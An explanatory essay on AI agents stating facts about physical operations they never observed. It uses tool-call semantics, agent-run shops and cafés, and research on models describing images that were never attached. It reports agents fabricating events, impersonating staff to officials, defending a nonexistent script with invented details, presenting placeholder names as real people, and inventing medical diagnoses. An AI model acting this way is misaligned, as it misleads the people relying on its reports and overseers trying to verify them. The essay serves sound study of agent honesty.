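# AI agents asserting facts about physical operations they cannot observe

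## What an agent receives about a physical operation

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by calling software tools. It might search the web, place an order, message a worker and update a file, reading the result of each step before taking the next. Companies have begun to use agents to write documents about physical operations (work and processes in the material world), such as logs, permit applications, clinical notes and progress reports. Often the agent that writes the document did not see, hear or measure the work. An unobserved claim is a statement about a physical operation made without any observation of the thing stated. Such a claim may well be true, but anyone who has to rely on it needs to know its basis, which depends on what information the agent received.

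An agent that manages a café writes "Refrigerator checked 08:00, 4 °C, OK" in the café's log. It has a schedule that lists a refrigerator check at 08:00 every day, and a message from the worker who opened up, "all good this morning". It has no tool that reads a thermometer.

The café is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. Since mid-April 2026, an agent named Mona, built on Google's Gemini model, has run a café in Stockholm for Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems by putting them in charge of small businesses. According to The Star's *The barista is human* (2026), Mona set up the electricity contract, secured permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and uses Slack to message the human baristas, who make the coffee. Mona was still in charge in November, when Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026) reported fewer than ten purchases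 on most days.

### Tool calls and their results

A language model by itself only produces text. To get anything else done it needs tools, and OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for programmers, sets out how these work. A tool is a piece of functionality that the developer tells the model it can use. A tool call is a special kind of response in which the model names a tool and supplies the inputs for it, for instance a weather tool with the input "Paris". The whole exchange takes five steps:

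1. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools.
2. The model returns a tool call.
3. The application runs the code behind the tool.
4. The application sends the output back to the model.
5. The model writes its answer, or makes another call.

The model takes no part in the third step. It receives only the output, typically a string of text in a format the developer chose, and continues from there.

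Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a shared standard for connecting models to outside software, allows a tool's output to contain text, images, audio, links to files and structured data, along with a flag for failure. A developer could therefore give an agent a photograph of a refrigerator's display. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, makes both the content and the error flag optional, and one of its sample results has neither. A model that receives such a result learns only that the application replied.

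Developers can also require a tool's results to follow a set format. A weather tool, for example, might have to return the temperature in Celsius as a number. This guards against garbled output but doesn't establish where the number came from, since any number passes.

Sample code in an OpenAI guide includes a weather function that returns hard-coded temperatures of 15 °C for Paris, 18 °C for Bogotá and 20 °C for everywhere else. It also includes an email function that prints its inputs on the programmer's screen and returns the status "sent" without sending anything. In the guide's example of a reply, the model gives the temperatures for Paris and Bogotá and says it has emailed Bob. A comment in the code explains that the functions stand in for the developer's real services, but that comment is not part of the output returned to the model. A real weather station and mail server could return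 exactly the same strings, and the model would have the same grounds for writing the same reply.

### What "ok" refers to

Even when an agent's tools call real services, a returned "ok" covers only the part of the job done by the software that sent it. Several layers usually lie between the agent and anything physical, and success is defined differently at each one.

The lowest layer is transport, which carries a request across a network. Apollo GraphQL's *Error handling* warns that the web status code on a tool call reflects this layer and not the outcome of the call. When a tool runs and fails, the failure is reported inside a response whose status code indicates success. Another status code, 202, means that a server has accepted a request but has not finished processing it. The definition reproduced in *2××*, a page on the web's success codes, calls this response "intentionally noncommittal",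 because the server might never act on the request and the web protocol has no way to send a second status code later. Similarly, the email tool of Globus, a service for managing research data, returns success once a mail service accepts the message, and its documentation says that it cannot guarantee delivery. Even if an email asking someone to check a refrigerator arrives, the refrigerator may still go unchecked.

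*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) describes how the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, acknowledged every message it delivered. These acknowledgements were never very helpful to applications, which needed to know whether the receiving computer had acted on the message. Plenty could go wrong between delivery and action, and only the program at the far end could send the acknowledgement they needed, in the paper's words "I did it" or "I didn't".

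The same paper describes a network at MIT that checked data on every hop between gateways but left it unprotected inside each gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes. The checks worked as designed but did not catch the fault, because the damage occurred inside the gateway. Application programmers knew of the checks and assumed the network was reliable. Over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners ended up comparing the files by hand with old listings.

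In the café, the far end is a person standing in front of a refrigerator, so a useful acknowledgement has to start with that person or with an instrument. It then needs an observation channel, which is any route by which information that depends on the state of the operation reaches the agent. A sensor reading, a photograph or a worker's message can be one. A simple test is whether anything the agent received would have been different if the refrigerator had been at 11 °C, or if nobody had gone near it. A thermometer reading would have been different, but the schedule would not, because its 08:00 slot looks the same whether or not anybody does the check. The "ok" that Slack returned after the agent sent a reminder would also have been the same, because it shows only that Slack accepted the message.

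### The tools of a real shop

For an agent in actual use, the inventory of channels can be very short. In early 2025 Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, worked with Andon Labs to put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office. The project's name was Project Vend and the agent's nickname was Claudius. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets on top of it and an iPad for self-checkout. Claudius had five things to work with:

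- a web search tool, for researching products;
- an email tool, for contacting wholesalers and requesting physical labour;
- tools for keeping notes, such as cash balances;
- Slack, where customers could ask for items and warn of delays or other problems;
- control over the prices on the checkout system.

Claudius could change the digits on the iPad. To get a can of drink into the refrigerator it had to ask, and employees of Andon Labs came by periodically to restock. The email tool could not send real email: Anthropic had it built for the experiment, the traffic actually ran through Slack, and Andon Labs played the part of the wholesaler without the agent having any indication of it. So the agent's picture of how its requests travelled was wrong, while people did turn up and fill the shelves. (Claudius also made some spectacularly false statements, which are a separate matter.)

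The list of five tools includes no camera, scale or thermometer. Anthropic credits Claudius with keeping track of stock and reordering when it ran low, but an agent can presumably do that without seeing the shelf, by adding up deliveries and sales and reading complaints. Its information about the premises was also text. According to Willison, in *Project Vend*, the instructions said that the model owned a vending machine with room for about ten products per slot, which loosely describes a refrigerator with baskets on it. A picture of the shop reproduced by The Decoder shows a display in the background reading 38°F, a little over 3 °C. Anyone walking past could have read it, but Claudius could have received the figure through its tools only if a person typed it into a message.

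A Learning Library transcript of a video about the shop follows one order of Swedish candy. Andon Labs staff pick up the candy, bring it to the office and load it into the machine. Claudius, the agent, then messages the customer that it is ready. Claudius can't see into the machine, so it could be relying on confirmation from the staff or on the expectation that they had done what it asked. Either is good enough for candy, since a customer would find out within a minute if the message was wrong.

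Andon Labs' later businesses have kept the arrangement. At its San Francisco store, the agent, Luna, hired two full-time workers for in-store operations (Fortune, 2026). In Stockholm, the agent Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove, according to an Andon Labs account quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026). When the staff said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Mona received both corrections because staff who knew the kitchen wrote back.

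### Four grounds for one line

A claim about a physical operation can rest on four kinds of grounds. A measurement is an instrument's reading of the thing in question, including any instrument error. A person's report comes from someone who was in a position to observe it. In an inference from plans or commands, the agent concludes that something happened because it was scheduled or because the agent ordered it. An assumption has no evidence specific to the occasion, so the writer fills the gap with a usual value or whatever the form seems to require.

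The log entry has four parts, and they do not share a ground.

| Part of the entry | What the agent has | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| "checked" | A schedule that lists a check; a message that does not mention the refrigerator | Inference from a plan, with weak support from a person's report |
| "08:00" | The hour on the schedule; the message's time stamp shows only when the worker wrote it | Inference from a plan |
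| "4 °C" | Nothing from that morning | Assumption |
| "OK" | "All good this morning" | A person's report, stretched to cover something the worker did not name |

The temperature is the most precise part of the line but is supported by the least evidence. The verdict, "OK", has a better source, because a person did write that all was good. But in a temperature log, a reader will take "OK" to mean that somebody compared a reading with a limit, and there was no reading to compare.

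Suppose the café buys a networked thermometer, which transmits 4 °C at 07:55. The worker writes, "looked over the fridge, door seal fine". The agent takes the time of the check from the schedule and assumes the thermometer is in the same compartment as the milk. It then writes, "Refrigerator checked 08:00, 4 °C, OK". This entry combines a measurement, a person's report, an inference and an assumption, but it is identical to the entry written without a thermometer, so someone who has only the log cannot tell the two apart.

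A temperature log exists to catch the rare morning when the check did not happen or the cooling failed. An entry inferred from the schedule and the staff's habits cannot do this, because it would be the same that morning as on any other. If the staff have not missed a check in a year and the refrigerator has held 4 °C throughout, the schedule and the habits are still decent evidence, arguably better than a vague message. The original entry is then very probably true, which would be enough for many purposes.

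A human manager filling in the log from a back office, with the same schedule and the same message, would have no better grounds for the entry than the agent, though the manager could walk over to the refrigerator and check. The agent could ask the worker in one line what the display shows, which is often the easiest way to find out, but the entry doesn't record whether anyone asked.

### Status report, record, certification

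How much it matters that a claim lacks a basis depends on the document it appears in, especially on what the reader may do with the claim.

A status report describes how far a task or process has progressed. Its reader may plan the next hour around it and should expect a newer report to replace it. If the owner asks at 08:30 whether the café can open, "should be fine, the morning shift reports all good" is a reasonable answer given the agent's evidence. The owner can follow up while the worker is still there and the refrigerator is still in the state the answer describes.

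People keep records so that others can rely on them later, sometimes in place of an inspection that is no longer possible. If a customer falls ill and someone opens the log three weeks later, nobody can check what the display showed, and the worker is unlikely to remember that particular morning. The entry was adequate at 08:30, but the evidence behind it is too weak for the way the reader now has to rely on it.

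The agent itself also reads the record later, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs as saying that once an old order drops out of the window, Mona has no memory of having placed it. Claudius had note-taking tools for the same reason. An agent that opens the log on Tuesday receives Monday's "4 °C" as the output of a tool, in much the same form as a thermometer reading, so the assumption looks like data unless Monday's entry also noted how the figure arose.

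A certification is a record in which an accountable person vouches that a stated condition holds. Its reader may rely on the statement and hold that person responsible if it is false. Suppose the café's owner signs a monthly temperature sheet for the food inspector that includes the 4 °C entry. The inspector can ask how the café got that figure, but the owner can produce only a schedule and a friendly message, neither of which contains a temperature.

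## Unobserved claims compared with errors, lies and hallucinations

The 4 °C in the café's log might well match what the display showed at 08:00 that morning. The fault is that the agent recorded the figure without any evidence from that day. "Mistake" is the wrong word if the figure is correct, and "lie" is too strong because the agent had no reason to doubt its guess.

### What counts as unobserved

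An unobserved claim is one that isn't based on any observation of the thing stated, whether the agent's own or someone else's. If the worker writes "fridge display shows 4", the agent's entry is based on an observation, because the message would probably have been different if the fridge had been warmer. This is true even if the worker misread the display, though the observation is then a bad one.

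"The thing stated" has a narrow meaning here. A message about the door seal does not cover the temperature, so a sentence about both can contain one observed claim and one unobserved claim.

Whether a claim is unobserved depends on the information the agent had received when it wrote the claim. An agent that has a camera but never opens the picture is in the same position as an agent with no camera. An agent that receives a reading of 11 °C and writes 4 °C has misreported an observation, which is a different and usually worse fault.

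Promises and forecasts fall outside the definition because readers know that nobody can have observed a future event. But they often imply a claim about the present. For example, "The milk will arrive at ten" suggests that somebody has ordered milk.

Probability theory gives a compact way to put the test. Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence E should move the odds on a hypothesis H:

odds after E = odds before E × P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

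Suppose the refrigerator is at a safe temperature on 98 mornings out of 100, so the odds that it is safe on a given morning are 49 to 1. The schedule contains the same line whether or not the temperature is safe, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 49 to 1 after the agent reads it. Now suppose the worker reports a safe reading on 90% of the safe mornings and, out of habit, on 10% of the unsafe ones. A message reporting a safe reading then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the odds to 441 to 1.

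An agent that relies only on the schedule will write "OK" a hundred times and be right 98 times. All hundred entries are unobserved claims, including the 98 true ones, and a reader cannot tell from the log which two are false.

### Error, hallucination, lie and indifference to truth

Several familiar terms for faulty statements overlap with this one, but they depend on different facts.

| Term | What it depends on | Can the statement be true? | Where to look for evidence |
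|---|---|---|---|
| Unobserved claim | What information reached the speaker | Yes | The speaker's inputs |
| Factual error | Whether the statement matches the world | No | The operation itself |
| Lie | Whether the speaker believes the statement is false and, on most accounts, means to mislead | Yes, if the liar is mistaken | Signs of what the speaker believed |
| Hallucination | Whether a model made up the content | Usually not, though usage varies | The model's inputs and sources |
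| Indifference to truth | Whether the speaker cares if the statement is true | Yes | What the speaker does when the truth is easy to find |

An agent can make an error without making an unobserved claim. If a faulty thermometer transmits 4 °C while the milk is at 11 °C, the agent's temperature entry is false but rests on a measurement. Repairing the thermometer fixes the problem. An agent that guesses because it has no thermometer needs one, or a form that lets it leave the temperature blank.

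A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. A human worker who writes "checked, 4 °C" out of habit, without going near the refrigerator, is lying about having checked, since people nearly always know whether they have just done something. The worker is probably not lying about the temperature, because they most likely believe it.

"Hallucination" is the usual word for content that a language model makes up. Most people reserve it for false content, but researchers who study machine-written summaries often apply it to any detail that the source text does not support, even a true one. In that broader sense, many unobserved claims are hallucinations, including every mirage (a confident description of an image that nobody supplied). But a model could make unobserved claims without inventing anything. For example, it could turn "check scheduled for 08:00" into "checked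 08:00", reporting a modest inference as an event.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described indifference to truth in the essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar keeps track of the truth to lead the listener away from it, while a bullshitter, in Frankfurt's sense, does not care whether a statement is true and may well say something true. In the anecdote Frankfurt uses as his main example, Fania Pascal, who had just had her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a run-over dog, and he replied in disgust that she did not know how a run-over dog feels. Frankfurt allows that Pascal may only have been using a figure of speech, but on Wittgenstein's harsher reading she was at fault for offering a description without trying to get it right.

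Pascal's remark resembles the log entry in that she had not observed the dog. Frankfurt's charge also concerns her attitude, which is harder to establish, and a language model's attitude is harder still. One rough test is whether the agent looks when it can. An agent that ignores an available thermometer is acting as an indifferent person would. An agent with no thermometer may compare the schedule, the past year's readings and the worker's message before it settles on 4 °C. That is a reasonable effort to get the figure right, but the entry still misleads anyone who takes it for a measurement.

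### Claudius and the contract signing

The best-known false claims by a deployed agent come from Claudius, the Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent that ran the shop in Anthropic's office. Anthropic reported that on the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that nobody named Sarah worked there, Claudius threatened to find other restocking services. Overnight, it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's home address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign the first contract with Andon Labs.

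The next morning Claudius said it would deliver products "in person", in a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, and Claudius responded by trying to send a series of emails to the company's security staff. Its notes then described a fictitious meeting with security at which it was told that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the employees and went back to running the shop.

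The statement about the visit was an unobserved claim, because it described a physical event and the agent had received no information about any visit. It was also false, and a hallucination by any usage of the term. There is little sign that it was a lie, because the emails to security don't fit well with an agent calmly deceiving its customers. The in-person delivery was a promise, so it falls outside the definition of an unobserved claim, but it implied that Claudius had a body.

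The invented meeting probably had the greatest potential to cause trouble later, because it was in the notes Claudius used as memory. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode. The story was easy to catch because people could reject it without going to Evergreen Terrace. If Claudius had instead said that someone had restocked the drinks at three o'clock, an employee would have had to open the refrigerator to check.

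### Mona's drawing of the street

Mona, the agent running the Stockholm café, made a claim in a picture. It applied for an outdoor seating permit through the police's online service. According to the Andon Labs account that Willison quotes, the first application included a sketch Mona had generated, although it had never seen the street outside. The police sent the application back for revision, and Mona later obtained the permit. Mona was running on Google's Gemini at the time.

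In a permit application, officials will read a sketch as a statement of where the pavement ends and how much room the tables leave for people walking past. Mona had observed none of this. The sketch could still have been roughly right, since streets are much alike. The police's response doesn't show whether it was, because an office can return even an accurate drawing if it lacks measurements. Mona could have asked a barista for a photograph. Even an old street-level picture from the web would have counted as an observation, though only of the street as it was when the picture was taken.

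The people who caught the problem had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Willison objects to this on ethical grounds and argues that a human operator should stay involved whenever an agent's outgoing actions affect other people. Andon Labs had used such a check before: its *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven vending machines run by agents, describes how a human reviewer stopped an agent from sending MIT an email that proposed to license the university's algorithms.

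Mona also did something much closer to lying. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the names of Andon Labs employees, reasoning that officials would reply faster to a human name. After being told to stop, it wrote again under another colleague's name. No such reasoning or correction has come out about the sketch, which looks more like something plausible that Mona produced because an attachment was required.

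### Luna, the tea and the lease

Andon Market is a San Francisco shop that sells books, candles, prints and games. Andon Labs opened it in April 2026 and put an agent named Luna in charge, with $100,000, a corporate card and instructions to make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for text and Google's Gemini Flash-Lite for voice. The voice model was faster and cheaper but more easily confused, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*, which draws on NBC News reporting.

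PYMNTS describes two false statements by Luna. Luna told a reporter that the shop sold tea, which it did not, and also claimed to have signed the lease. Axel Backlund, one of Andon Labs' two founders, told Good Morning America that the founders had signed it.

The tea claim is unusual because Luna had the means to check it. Luna lists inventory and sales data among its tools in *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post written 13 days after the opening. This data can be wrong about what is on a shelf, but it depends on what the shop has bought and sold. If Luna answered without consulting the data, the claim was unobserved because Luna neglected to check. If Luna had the data and it showed no tea, Luna misreported it. Only the agent's log could show which happened.

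Luna mentioned tea again a few weeks after the opening, in a telephone interview that Sherwood News published as *We interviewed the CEO of Andon Market*. It listed tea first among the shop's goods, put the margin on tea and chocolate at 30% to 40%, and said that both outsold the tungsten cubes by volume. The shop may have started stocking tea by then, in which case the same claim that had been false was now true. Andon Market's website that spring did not include tea among the eight kinds of goods it listed, though it did mention chocolate. The website is also weak evidence, since Luna ran it.

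The lease raises a different problem. If Luna was told in its instructions who had signed, it contradicted that information. If it was told only that there was a lease, it may have filled in the signatory from its role as an owner who had "opened" a shop. In that case, the claim is unobserved in the same way as Claudius's visit, and it sounds more reasonable only because it doesn't include a cartoon address.

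### A shop seen through a camera

Luna is a harder case than Claudius in one respect, because it could see part of its shop. Stan reports that Luna ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line, but Luna's own list of tools in the blog post contains no camera. Luna may have gained camera access later or left it off the list. Either way, the configuration file is a more reliable record of an agent's tools than the agent's own description.

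Suppose a camera sends the agent a still image of the front table every ten minutes. The agent can observe that two tungsten cubes were on the table at 14:00. If only one is there at 14:10, it can infer that somebody moved or bought the other. It cannot observe the stockroom, what happens between pictures, or anything a picture doesn't show, such as smell or weight. "The table looks tidy" might be an observed claim, while "the staff tidied up after the delivery" is an inference, and both could appear in one sentence of a daily report.

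Luna told the Sherwood interviewer that people pick up a cube, "feel how heavy it is for its size", and get hooked. A camera could have shown someone picking up a cube. Luna also cited emails, calls and Google reviews that asked about the product, and staff might have passed on what customers said. Luna's statement might instead come from the many descriptions of tungsten in a model's training data, nearly all of which mention the weight. Tungsten is startlingly heavy, and the claim is very likely true, which is enough for a journalist. It would not be enough for a report to a supplier on how customers respond to the product, because the supplier would want to know whether anyone had watched a customer.

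A partial camera view can make an agent's record harder to judge than no view at all, because readers who know the agent has a camera may assume it can see the whole shop. If they knew it had no camera, they would discount everything it said about the shelves. Readers therefore have to compare each claim with what the camera could show from its position at that moment.

The shop's website openly describes Luna as something that "has never held a book, smelled a candle, or felt the sun". The same page advertises "scents that turn a room into a place". Frankfurt named advertising as one of the fields richest in bullshit, and a human copywriter could also have written the line about scents without smelling anything. Readers expect this in advertisements but not in stock reports, which the same agent also writes.

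### Did Luna lie?

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists Luna in its incident database under the title *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026). The entry's summary, labelled "AI generated", says that Luna "lied about store actions". The OECD notes that the information does not represent its official views.

There is a case for saying that the agent "lied." If a human shopkeeper told a reporter that she had signed a lease when other people had signed it, the reporter would call that a lie, and an agent making the same claim misleads the listener just as much. "Lied" also puts some pressure on the company that deployed the agent, while "hallucinated" can sound like an excuse.

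But inferring that a speaker knew a claim was false assumes that the speaker remembers the facts, as people remember whether they signed a lease. Luna's memory was less reliable. It wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts, as Stan reports, and Andon Labs had to ask it to search its memory for the rules. Luna was also one of several agents. Fortune describes each of these businesses as a system in which a lead agent works with sub-agents for procurement, customer communications and logistics, and Luna told Sherwood News that a separate voice agent, Wren, took calls using Luna's briefings. If the voice model made the claim about the lease, it may never have received the relevant facts.

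The available evidence therefore supports "Luna said something false" but not "Luna lied" or "Luna hallucinated", because either diagnosis would require checking the log. To show a lie, the log would have to contain the correct information shortly before the false statement, preferably with some reasoning that connected the two.

An agent in the vending business came close to meeting that standard. The *Safety Report* describes a conversation in which someone from Andon Labs asked who on the agent's team made sure that prices were fair. The agent, built on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, invented a pricing and finance team with four roles, and the questioner asked for names. In its reasoning, the agent wrote that it had no actual names and must not "fabricate real names". It then chose four placeholders and presented them as the names of people on the team. There is some doubt about whether this met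 the standard, because the model seems to have treated generic names as permissible, but it did not tell the questioner that the names were placeholders.

Andon Labs is cautious about most of its own cases, writing that deception "can be hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness". It says that when its agents give out false information, such as the wrong status for a special order, they usually do so unintentionally, because the correct information has dropped out of the context window or the agent has forgotten to use a tool that would have verified the claim. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona*, however, says that an agent in the company's simulated vending business "intentionally lied" to suppliers about competitors' prices. A simulation is at least a good place to test such a charge, since the experimenters have the agent's full log and control the facts.

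### Why the agent's explanation does not settle it

In the Sherwood interview, Luna explained why it had broken a promise to call back. It had mentioned that its voice agent sometimes made such promises, and the interviewer said Luna had made the same promise to Sherwood News and had not called. Luna apologised, said it could not make outbound calls, and blamed itself for not covering this in the briefing to Wren.

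Luna's explanation is plausible, and Andon Labs could check it against the briefing. On its own it is weak evidence, because Luna gave it in response to a complaint that already contained most of the facts, and a model can write a fluent account of a cause even when it has no information about it.

Two earlier agents defended false claims by inventing more details. Claudius explained its claims to be a person by citing a meeting that never happened. In the *Safety Report*, an agent running on GPT-5 said that it used an internal script to fill an Amazon shopping cart for a human to approve. It had no such script. When an employee asked whether it was lying, it replied that it intended no deception and that the script ran on a back-end server the employee couldn't see. When pressed further, it gave a name and a list of inputs for the supposed script. None of these details was evidence that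 the script existed. When threatened with shutdown, the agent offered to stop preparing carts but did not admit that it had never prepared any.

Luna's blog post contains a milder example. Someone on Hacker News had asked for logs showing which decisions humans made and which the AI made. Luna answered by describing its working week, including orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards that, it said, no human had approved beforehand. The description may be accurate, but the person had asked for logs because logs do not depend on Luna's own account.

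### How often this happens

These cases don't establish how often agents make false or unsupported claims about physical matters. Andon Labs reports more than 500 users, six models and $14,000 in sales for its vending machines up to August 2025, but says only that false statements occur "from time to time". Without a count of all the agents' statements about physical matters, and of how many were false or unsupported, nobody can tell whether episodes like Claudius's are rare or common.

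Andon Labs also chose which cases to publish, anonymised the examples in the report and cut messages it considered irrelevant. Most of the customers worked at AI companies or similar firms, and on most days several of them tried to fool each agent, which the company concedes may make the setting less realistic.

The published cases are also biased in a way that better reporting would not fix. People notice a false claim when it is absurd or causes them trouble, but they have no reason to report an agent that writes "restocked this morning" based on a schedule and happens to be right. The published cases are therefore nearly all false claims, and they probably give a poor picture of unobserved claims in general, most of which may be correct and unremarkable.

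Automated monitoring does not solve this problem. Andon Labs uses other language models to read the agents' messages in short stretches and flag misconduct, but it acknowledges that in many cases this system lacks the context to verify whether an agent is telling the truth. Like the agents, a monitor that reads only messages cannot observe the refrigerator.

One company owns all three businesses, and its stated aim is to expose failures of this sort. These cases establish that deployed agents have made such claims, and show in some detail how they made them. They cannot be used to estimate how often agents do so in an ordinary hospital, warehouse or building firm.

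### What has changed since

Project Vend improved in its second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) describes how Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with software for tracking customers and orders, a web browser, and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Weeks with a loss became rare. In the first phase, Claudius had quoted low prices and optimistic delivery times without checking them. One of the most effective changes was instructing it to check both with its research tools before answering. Quoted prices rose and waiting times got longer, but both became more realistic.

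That is good evidence that a required check can improve what an agent says about the physical world, at least where the answer is on a supplier's website. It is not direct evidence about the state of the shelves, because the new tools dealt with records, web pages, forms and payments, and people still stacked the products. Anthropic reports that discounts fell by about 80% but gives no comparable figure for false statements. Claudius also remained easy to persuade. A message from a person is an observation channel, but it can need checking too. When an employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the organisation had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive, Claudius accepted the result and then announced that the colleague who had proposed the name was the new chief executive.

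The other two agents now run on different models. A photograph published with KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* on 2 December 2026 shows a tablet in Andon Market listing Luna's model as Claude Fable 5.2, so the claims about tea and the lease are evidence about an older system. Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that Andon Labs had moved Mona from Gemini to GPT-5.5 by June. Kajetan Grzelczak, a barista at the café, noticed that Mona used to let things be but now double-checks the café's stock, down to the box.

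Grzelczak attributes this to the new model, which is one person's impression, but the habit is right for an agent that cannot see its own stockroom. Mona did not apply it when booking a delivery for five o'clock on a Sunday morning. Mona failed to work out that the driver had neither a code nor a key, and nobody was there to let the driver in.

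## Descriptions of inputs that were never supplied

Outsiders can rarely establish what information a deployed agent had when it made a claim. An experimenter can remove that doubt by asking a model about an image without attaching one, then checking whether the model reports that the image is missing.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, use the term "mirage" for a confident description of a picture that was never supplied. They distinguish it from ordinary hallucination, such as adding a false detail to a real picture, because the model invents the whole picture and the rest of the conversation builds on it.

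### The Phantom-0 test

Asadi and colleagues wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 questions with ten in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, licence plates, circuit diagrams and paintings. They sent each question as text only, with no further instructions. A typical question asks what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". If a question could make sense without a picture, such as one about the phase of the moon, they added "Answer based on the image." GPT-5 judged whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of answers that did neither.

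The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had average mirage rates above 60%. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number on a Texas licence plate as "BYR 3342" and the number of people in a crowd as 98. When asked to identify the tissue on a slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, and both included anatomical details that fit their answers.

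The researchers then added an instruction of a kind common in evaluations, telling the models to base their statements on "the visual evidence in the data". Most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%, even though the instruction sounds like a warning against invention. A line stating that the message had one attachment also raised the rates sharply. It worked even in the companies' chat apps, where the models had otherwise noticed a missing image more often than through the programming interface. Agents usually run through that interface, and software that announces an attachment after a failed upload would accidentally recreate the experiment.

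### Invented diseases

To see what the models invent, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose a skin mole, a heart trace, a brain scan, a chest X-ray and a pathology slide, 200 times each. They told the model there was one attachment, but attached nothing. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diagnoses of disease together outnumbered them. Melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment came up especially often.

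Some of this bias may come from the request. "Final diagnosis" suggests there is something to diagnose, and people tend to photograph the moles that worry them. A model that reproduces the typical case would therefore tend to report disease. The invented reports can also err the other way. GPT-5 answered one Phantom-0 question about a chest X-ray with a full report of normal findings. A patient who receives a false melanoma diagnosis will probably see a doctor, who will look at the skin, but one who receives a false all-clear may not seek further care.

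### The mirage score

Developers usually measure a model's ability to interpret images with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. Asadi and colleagues ran benchmarks with the images removed and defined a score for the result:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 456 of them (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% correctly with them. Its mirage score is the ratio of these two accuracies, 71%. Across four models and six benchmarks, the models' average mirage scores were between 70% and 80%, and scores tended to be highest on medical benchmarks.

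The score overstates the problem somewhat because it counts lucky guesses. With five options per question, random guessing would get 20% right. Subtracting 20 points from both of GPT-5.1's accuracies lowers the ratio to 57%. The effect is stronger on yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50% right. A model that gets 75% right with images would then have a mirage score of 67% even if it only guessed without them. A high score also does not show that a model ignores images when it has them, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that it does.

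They also proposed a cleaned version of each benchmark, which drops every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without images. For MicroVQA this left 240 questions, and GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% of them right with the images, which is worse than random guessing. The filter removes questions that a model guessed correctly by luck as well as easy ones, so many of the remaining questions probably have wording that points to a wrong answer. The cleaned set can help rank the models used to filter it, which is its stated purpose, but 15.4% is a poor estimate of how well GPT-5.1 interprets images.

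### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The researchers trained a small language model that cannot accept images on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On unseen test questions, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The underlying model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

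This is strong evidence that ReXVQA's answers are partly predictable from the wording of the questions, the options and how common each finding is. We can learn little from it about radiologists, who presumably had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source and who don't get a list of options in a clinic. A hospital that buys software because of its score on such a benchmark does not know whether the software can read an X-ray.

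The small model also wrote explanations, and the researchers could not distinguish some of them from the benchmark's own. Someone reading only the model's answers would have found that they were mostly correct and seemed to come from X-rays. Neither accuracy nor a convincing explanation therefore shows that a claim is based on an observation.

### Guessing compared with assuming

Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without images, using two prompts. The first left the model to assume that an image was present. The second added that the image had been removed, told the model to take its best guess "based on your knowledge", and asked for a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks with the second prompt. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, accuracy was higher with the first prompt in 23 subjects, higher with the second in five, and tied in two. If the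 prompts were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about once in a thousand tries.

The researchers infer that the model responds in one of two ways. It either guesses cautiously from clues in the question, or assumes there is an image and constructs one, drawing on hidden patterns that it does not use when guessing. They acknowledge that they did not observe this mechanism directly.

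The drop in accuracy may have a simpler explanation, because the added instruction changed several things at once, any of which could have lowered accuracy. "Based on your knowledge" might have led the model to rely on its knowledge of biology instead of test-taking cues, such as one option being much more detailed than the rest, which would be ordinary instruction-following. The added instruction also conflicted with the standard prompt, which still told the model to answer from the image.

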